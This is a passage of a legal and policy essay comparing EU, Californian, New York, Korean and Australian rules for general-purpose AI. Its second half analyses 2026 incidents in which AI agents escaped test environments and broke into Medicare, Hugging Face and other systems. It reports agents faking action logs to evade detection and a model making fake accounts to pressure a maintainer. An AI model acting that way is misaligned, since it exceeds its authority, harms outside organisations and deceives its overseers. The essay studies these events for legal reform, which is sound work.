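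The Danish draft covers only digital imitations, so it would not stop a human mimic. It also does not cover private copies or the suppliers of tools. A singer could get a cloned song taken down, but the developer could keep offering the model that made it.

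## Writing an AI statute that covers general-purpose models

A horizontal AI statute can require a developer to change the model itself, whatever people use it for. The EU was the first to write such duties into a general AI law.

### How the EU came to regulate models

The EU's 2021 proposal set its tiers by use, on the assumption that whoever built a system knew what it was for and what had gone into it. Systems for screening job applicants, for example, would have faced strict rules, as Uuk notes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). If an employment agency had bought access to a language model and built a tool to rank applicants, the agency would have had to meet those rules, including rules on the quality of training data that only the model's developer could see. The developer, whose model had no particular purpose, might have had no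 duties at all.

EU governments were working on this gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. Slovenia, which was chairing the council of EU governments, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. France developed the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed that developers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of such systems surprised legislators in 2023, by which time ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Uuk objects that people had spotted the gap much earlier. He has reasons to tell the story as a success, since he helped shape the later rules and works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that raised the gap in an August 2021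 consultation, but the dates support him.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed tiered duties for the models themselves. According to Gstrein and colleagues, several governments challenged the Parliament's position that autumn, and general-purpose AI was among the most controversial issues in the negotiations. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

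The EU was lucky that the AI Act was still a bill when ChatGPT came out, so it could add a chapter on general-purpose models. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the Act would already have been law, and the EU would have had to start a new legislative process to amend it.

### Which models the Act covers

Article 3(63) of the Act, which Schwab and colleagues quote, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also requires that other companies be able to build the model into a variety of products.

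Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model generally qualifies if training it took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations (such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, and a model built for one job, such as forecasting the weather, will probably fall outside the definition however large it is.

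The EU AI Act gives providers of every general-purpose model on the market some basic duties, but the strictest duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread through the products that people build on the models.

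The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. This figure is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of businesses and people using the model.

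A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The developer therefore has to show that a model above the threshold is an exception, while the Commission has to show that a model below it is dangerous enough to include.

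### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Developers can estimate the computation before they start training, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. The training software then does about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

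For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the product is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU systemic-risk line (10^25) | California's line (10^26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

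A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the EU's compute threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data falls below both, but it is still far above the threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations in the Commission's guidelines, so its developer has the basic duties.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the formula's total. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time would have the same total as the smaller model in the table. The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards good attempts. The EU and California count the computation used for this too,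 so a developer that relied on the formula alone could underestimate its total.

*Distillation* is harder to cover with a threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers written by a large "teacher" model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions for the 30-billion-parameter model. Writing them takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the student on them takes about 2 × 10^23 more. The Act counts the computation used to make such data, but the student's total is only about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. The student may still have learned much of the teacher's skill at hacking.

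A model can also perform better after training if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. None of this changes the total compute used to train the model, so two companies could have identical models with the same legal status and get very different abilities out of them.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* had already warned in February 2025 that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. The Act's drafters expected some of this. Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold", which the EU should adjust over time and supplement with tests of what models can do. The Commission can also designate a distilled model that falls below the threshold, provided it finds out what the model can do. California has no such power, so its law covers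 only models above 10^26.

### What developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, and meet the copyright duties. The employment agency could therefore ask the developer what its model can and cannot do. The exemption for open models does not apply to open models that pose systemic risk.

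Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate the model, including through *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it behave badly. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

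These duties fit on a single page, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. Uuk writes that nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft the code. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can show compliance by following it. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

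The safety chapter requires signatories to examine four dangers in every model with systemic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. They must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks.

For cyberattacks, the developer first describes how its model could contribute to one, for example by finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing a program to exploit it. It then defines levels of ability, such as repeating a published attack or carrying out a new one without an expert's help, and decides in advance which safeguards each level requires. It tests the model against those levels, and outside evaluators normally test it too. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.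 Because each developer chooses its own levels, two companies could set them quite differently, and the AI Office has to judge whether each set is good enough.

Article 101, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent, but the Commission doesn't have to show that the model hurt anybody. It can also fine a developer for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model, so it is risky for a developer to say nothing and wait for the Commission to find proof.

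### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes programmers' code. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required, as the Commission has admitted. Although the duty to report already applied, the Commission could not yet fine a company for ignoring it.

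The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

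On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order". He also mentioned the possibility of recalling models, the strongest measure in the Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how each company had changed its safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

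As of early December 2026, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

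Staffing is one reason for the slow start. The AI Office employs more than 125 people, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that only about 40 of them work in its AI safety unit. The other reason is that it is unclear whether the Act covers what happened.

The escapes happened during tests, so the Act's exception for research may cover them. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) also excludes such models. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk nevertheless applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that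 there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market.

The text supports both readings. Article 55 names risks from a model's development, which would be odd if nothing before release counted. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and the definition of that category excludes a model still being tested. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that never leaves the laboratory and strongest for one that the company later released, since the Act clearly covers the released model and its developer had to consider how it was developed.

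### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower group of developers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The last category is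 cleverly drafted because it uses definitions from criminal law without requiring the prosecutor to find a guilty person.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. But anybody can read and criticise the framework, whereas the most detailed reports under the EU's code go to the AI Office.

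New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It originally differed a good deal from California's law, but the legislature amended it in 2026 to use much of California's wording, including the 10^26 threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

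South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both models and uses. It has separate duties for "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and hiring, and for labelling generated material. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The threshold for these duties is 10^26 operations used in training, combined with other conditions. It is easier to change because it is set in a government decree rather than in the Act. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

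The four jurisdictions differ most visibly in how quickly they want to hear about accidents:

| Rule | What has to be reported | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another computer | 5 days |
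| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
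| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No duty to report each incident separately | None |

The code allows more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because a critical infrastructure failure can still be spreading while the developer writes its report. The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that makes little effort to find out has longer to report.

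The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a small company's server and copied its customer records, the developer would probably not have to report it in California, because nobody was physically hurt. Under the EU's code, the developer might have to report it within five days.

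Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and others, who found further gaps. Neither law has a way to combine small incidents that together would be serious enough to report, requires reports of near misses, or lets a regulator treat an incident as more urgent because the harm is irreversible. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes. An AI regulator that hears only about actual harm will learn about new kinds of failure later than it needs to.

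### Looking for dangers that nobody has named

A legislature that knows only that models may be dangerous can still require developers to find out how. If testers discover next year that a new model can persuade bank staff to transfer money, Article 55 would require the developer to assess that risk, provided it is large enough to be systemic, even though the Act never mentions bank transfers. This is the best argument for a horizontal statute, and it partly answers the complaint that rules about models are "broad but shallow", because the duty becomes specific when somebody tests a particular model.

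California's SB 53 benefits less from this than the EU's law does. It defines catastrophic risk by a closed list of kinds of conduct, so a developer that found a new way for a model to seriously harm people would have no duty under SB 53 to address it unless it fit the list.

The duty is only as effective as the tests developers run. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000. A developer that tests it in 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. If the model has a million conversations a day after release, the problem will occur about ten times daily. Testers can improve their chances by choosing difficult situations, but they have to guess which ones those are. Tests may also be getting harder to run. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically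 harder to monitor.

Regulators also rely heavily on what developers tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much computation a developer used. At present, a company that undercounts the computation it used may never come to the AI Office's attention.

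Vague categories give developers another way to avoid their duties. A systemic risk has to be "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A company accused of letting its chatbot undress people in photographs could reply that small, cheap models do this too, so the risk is not specific to powerful ones. It could also argue that a new danger was not "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that also limits the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission has good answers to both arguments, but establishing them in court would take months or years.

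The most serious gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. A developer may keep its strongest model to itself and use it to write software or design the next model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's rules can apply when a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But a model used only for research inside the lab probably falls outside the rules, even if it is more capable than any model on sale. The Commission's strongest powers, such as withdrawing a model from the market, would also do little good because the model was never on the market.

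California's SB 53 deals better with developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. SB 53 covers fewer models and fewer kinds of danger than the EU's law, but it applies earlier because it covers internal use.

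A legislature starting now could combine the two by keeping an exemption for research but ending it whenever a model above the compute threshold can act on computers its developer does not control. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. This wording would give them a legal basis for doing so before release. It would also cover nearly every test in which an agent can use the internet. That is a heavy burden, but it would fall only on the few developers that can afford to train such models, and they could avoid it by testing on a closed network.

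## Testing both approaches on harm that nobody intended

In 2026, AI agents working on tasks that people had set them broke into government and company computers that nobody had told them to enter. These intrusions are a hard test for both approaches because criminal law normally requires a guilty person and AI statutes apply mainly to models on sale.

### What the agents did

Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the Medicare breach began when OpenAI's research team asked one of its agents to search the internet for information on public spending on medicines. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Then, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), it got into the Medicare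 Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the incidents had happened during internal training and evaluation.

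The intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was much larger. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they gained access to it and searched for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July.

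Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three intrusions. Its models had been doing a hacking exercise against simulated targets, but somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models treated the real organisations they reached as part of the exercise. In one case, according to the security company Clearwater (2026), a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

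The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it gave agents a simulated network to attack and access to the real internet. OpenAI writes that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took two unsanctioned actions during the test, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went further, submitting malicious code to a real software project and making fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted.

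The people in charge wanted the models to do different things in these cases, which affects their legal position. OpenAI's staff wanted the Medicare agent to do research. In the other cases, staff wanted the models to hack, but only into targets set up for that purpose.

### Australia's Criminal Code, element by element

Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, names two offences in the country's Criminal Code that could apply to such intrusions. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to restricted data and carries up to two years in prison. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to data by someone who is reckless about the damage and carries up to ten years.

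| What the prosecutor must prove | What happened in the Medicare case | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Section 478.1:* a person caused access to restricted data | OpenAI's staff started the agent, which read non-public files | Probably |
| The access was unauthorised | Services Australia had not allowed it | Yes |
| The person intended to cause the access | Staff asked for research on medical spending | No, on the known facts |
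| The person knew the access was unauthorised | OpenAI found out almost two months later | No |
| *Section 477.2:* a person caused an unauthorised change to data | The agent added a test file | Probably |
| The person knew the change was unauthorised | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of it at the time | No |
| The person was reckless about impairing the data, or its security or operation | The file was small, and there is no public evidence that staff foresaw any damage | Probably not |

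Causation is less of an obstacle than it looks, because under the Code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. An engineer who starts an agent could therefore be found to have caused the agent's access. The Code also applies to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia. The definition of "restricted data" requires that an access control system restrict the files. A defence lawyer might dispute that one did, but the prosecution would probably win that point.

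The main difficulty is proving intention, which Sparke Helmore writes could be hard where a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant or expected the agent to enter the portal.

The words "in the ordinary course of events" could cause developers more trouble in future. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a developer learns from such a review that one run in 100 million ends in an intrusion, then starts another billion runs without changing anything. It should expect about ten intrusions, and if the runs are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. A prosecutor could argue that the developer was aware that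 intrusions would occur, but a judge might require awareness of access to the particular system involved. That question appears to be open.

A prosecutor could also try the Code's rules on companies, which are unusually broad. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that "authorised or permitted" an offence, and the prosecution can prove permission by showing a corporate culture that tolerated or led to lawbreaking. Running an AI agent on the live internet without the usual safeguards might be evidence of such a culture. But these rules are written for prohibited acts carried out by an employee, agent or officer, and a legal "agent" is a person who acts for another, not software. Applying the rules to an AI agent's acts would stretch the Code about as far as prosecutors stretched forgery law against Gold and Schifreen.

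The models sometimes produced text that would be damning if an employee had written it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The law does not treat that sentence as anybody's knowledge. A legislature could change this by attributing a model's reasoning to its developer, but that reasoning may become less informative. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to train models not to write incriminating things, which would make the models harder to monitor.

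The simplest amendment would be to punish negligence as well as intention. The Code already allows a court to judge a company's negligence by adding together the conduct of all its staff, even if no individual was negligent. That rule would work well against a developer whose safety failings were spread across several teams. But under a general offence of negligent hacking, users could also be prosecuted for choosing a bad product. The offence would cover a woman who asks an AI agent to find her an earlier dentist's appointment, if the agent breaks into the booking system and moves another patient's appointment. To exclude users like her, the amendment would have to be limited to people who train, test or sell agents, which would make it much like part of an AI statute.

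### The same gap in British and American law

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act would fail for the same reason. An engineer who started the Medicare agent made a computer perform a function and intended to get data, but she apparently expected the agent to use data it was allowed to see. Even the more serious British offences, for which recklessness about damage is enough, require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. Prosecutors also could not easily use the Act against the AI Security Institute, because the Crown generally cannot be prosecuted. They could charge individual officials, but would have to prove the same knowledge.

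American law requires intentional access to a computer, even for the offence that doesn't require proof of fault for the damage. Robert Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas Anthropic's staff meant their models to attack only simulated ones.

In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a US federal appeals court held that a company's knowledge is the sum of its employees' knowledge. This might help a prosecutor in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that it had let the evaluations continue.

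Together, these facts suggest that OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble. It had also set its models tasks that might have had no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. But knowing that a model might escape is different from intending it to enter Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The evidence supports recklessness or negligence much better than intention.

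These warnings are weaker evidence in the Medicare case because they concerned agents that reached the internet when they were supposed to be isolated, whereas OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to use the internet. A prosecutor would need to show that the company should have expected a research assistant to start hacking.

Victims who sue under the American hacking statute face the same requirement, because they have to show that the defendant violated the statute. Suing for negligence avoids that problem, but victims then have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused a loss the law compensates. Australia's privacy law offers little more. It includes a new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but Sparke Helmore doubts that individuals could get the evidence to prove recklessness. In the Medicare case, it is not clear that anybody's privacy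 was invaded.

### Rules for models still in the laboratory

Whether the EU's AI Act covered these events depends on the unresolved dispute about its research exclusion. In the Hugging Face case, most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had announced a limited preview of it in late June. The Act might therefore apply only to the smaller part of the intrusion, which would be awkward because both models were working on the same kind of task on OpenAI's computers.

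If the Act did apply, its duties to reduce systemic risks and to secure the developer's computers would both have been relevant, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Act allows fines for negligence, so a fine would not require proof that anyone intended the harm.

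The Act's reporting duty would have been less useful to Australia. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by results such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. As far as is known, the Medicare breach caused none of these, although the EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels and perhaps to national authorities in Europe. The duty does not require a developer whose model enters a computer to tell the computer's owner.

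California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly, at least for models above its compute threshold. But Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. He seems to be right about the Medicare case, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

He may be too pessimistic about Hugging Face. Casar's letter says investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. That could count under SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers outside a test designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not falsified records. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it harder to argue that the risk of catastrophe had not increased.

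The state could also use SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. If OpenAI promised in its framework to stop a test after a security alert, California's attorney general could compare that promise with what happened on 27 June and 5 July, without needing to know what any engineer intended. If OpenAI made no such promise, this route would fail.

### How Australia changed course

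In 2024 the Australian government consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which it described as a way to give people confidence that protections were in place (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). It proposed covering highly capable general-purpose models too, reasoning that nobody could foresee all their uses and risks. A legislature would want such a category to cover an agent that turns from research to hacking.

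The government abandoned the ten guardrails in 2025, as Region (2026) reports, and published a National AI Plan that December. The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, promised "targeted laws where needed". Otherwise, Australia would rely on existing law and amend it as harms emerged.

The government had begun to change this policy before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. In July 2026, the government announced a set of national standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Information Age reported that a new Office of AI would draft them and that legislation was expected in early 2027. Much of the attention then was on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian writers and artists. The breach made safety a much larger part of the plan.

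Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, ordered a rapid review, and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. On 10 November ministers published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

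The government's plan combines an AI statute with possible changes to criminal law. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists requirements for security controls during both development and deployment. If the final text keeps that wording, Australia will avoid much of the European argument about when a model comes under the law.

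Xinhua reports that the review asked the government to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. This recommendation goes further than current EU or Californian law. Depending on the wording, it could cover near misses, such as when OpenAI's agent failed to get non-public data from the first Australian agency it tried. The company could have taken that attempt as a warning of what happened next.

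Covering only companies "operating in Australia" may leave a gap, because an agent can enter a Medicare server from the laboratory of a developer that sells nothing in the country. The Criminal Code already covers intrusions with results in Australia, so a new criminal offence could apply to that developer in law, though collecting evidence abroad would be difficult.

The government accepted a recommendation to "consider options" for criminal law, which is a smaller promise than the headlines suggest. The options included criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new rules and a separate failure-to-prevent offence. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the reason was that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

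### How failure-to-prevent offences work

A *failure-to-prevent offence* makes an organisation guilty because it did not take reasonable steps to stop a specified wrong. Britain created the best-known example in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010. Suppose a salesman for a building company bribes an official to win it a contract. To convict the company, prosecutors have to prove the bribe and his connection with the company, but not that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

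A company can be convicted even if it responds well after discovering wrongdoing. Skansen Interiors, a British refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, discovered in 2014 that its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. It stopped a further payment and reported the matter to the police. At trial it argued that a small firm did not need elaborate rules, but a jury convicted it in 2018. The firm was dormant by then and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment.

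Parliament used a similar design for fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offence took effect in September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. Australia has had its own offence of failing to prevent bribery of foreign officials since 2024.

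None of these laws would have applied to the Medicare breach, even if Parliament had added hacking to the list of crimes. They excuse prosecutors from proving the company's state of mind, but they still require a person to have committed the underlying crime. The salesman intended to bribe the official, but OpenAI's agent is not a person, and nobody who worked with it is known to have intended to hack Medicare. If Parliament copied the British law, prosecutors would therefore still be unable to prove fault, because they would need to prove the associate's instead of the company's.

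The Australian review's suggested offence avoids this problem, perhaps deliberately, because it would not require a person to commit a crime first. It would apply where a company is responsible for "an AI model that engages in harmful conduct", as quoted by Information Age, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the idea as a world first.

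The drafters would then have to define "harmful conduct", a very broad phrase for a criminal law, since it could include bad medical advice or a clumsy investment tip. They could instead list the physical parts of existing offences, such as unauthorised access to restricted data, and require no fault element for what the model does. This resembles California's method of asking whether conduct would be murder or theft if a human had done it. The list would cover the Medicare breach, and developers would know which results to avoid, but it would miss new kinds of harm that no existing offence describes.

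They would also need to decide who is responsible. The review's wording points to the model's developer. But in the British test, a government institute ran the agents, connected them to the internet and set their instructions. Anthropic could reasonably say that the institute was better placed to prevent what Mythos 5 did. A duty on whoever controls the run would fit that case, and it would still bind OpenAI and Anthropic when they test their own models.

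### Proof and penalties

Michael Duffy, a law professor at Monash University, welcomes the government's interest but told Dynamic Business that it would be difficult to work out whether harms were foreseeable and to prove fault. How serious this problem is depends partly on how the offence is drafted. If "failed to take reasonable steps" is an element of the offence, the prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, even though most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. If reasonable steps are a defence, as in British bribery law, the developer has to produce the evidence itself.

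Even with the burden shifted, a court would still have to decide what was reasonable in June 2026. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and given agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity on Australian websites and alerted staff to review it. This suggests precautions were available, but the company introduced them after learning from the incidents, and a court should not judge it in hindsight. The British government publishes guidance on adequate procedures for preventing bribery. A regulator would need to publish similar guidance for agents and keep it up to date.

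Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful" than criminal ones. He compares this approach to workplace safety law, with civil penalties for unreasonable conduct and criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety. A regulator seeking a civil penalty would normally have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. It could also act against a developer for testing agents without proper monitoring, even if no agent had yet broken into anything.

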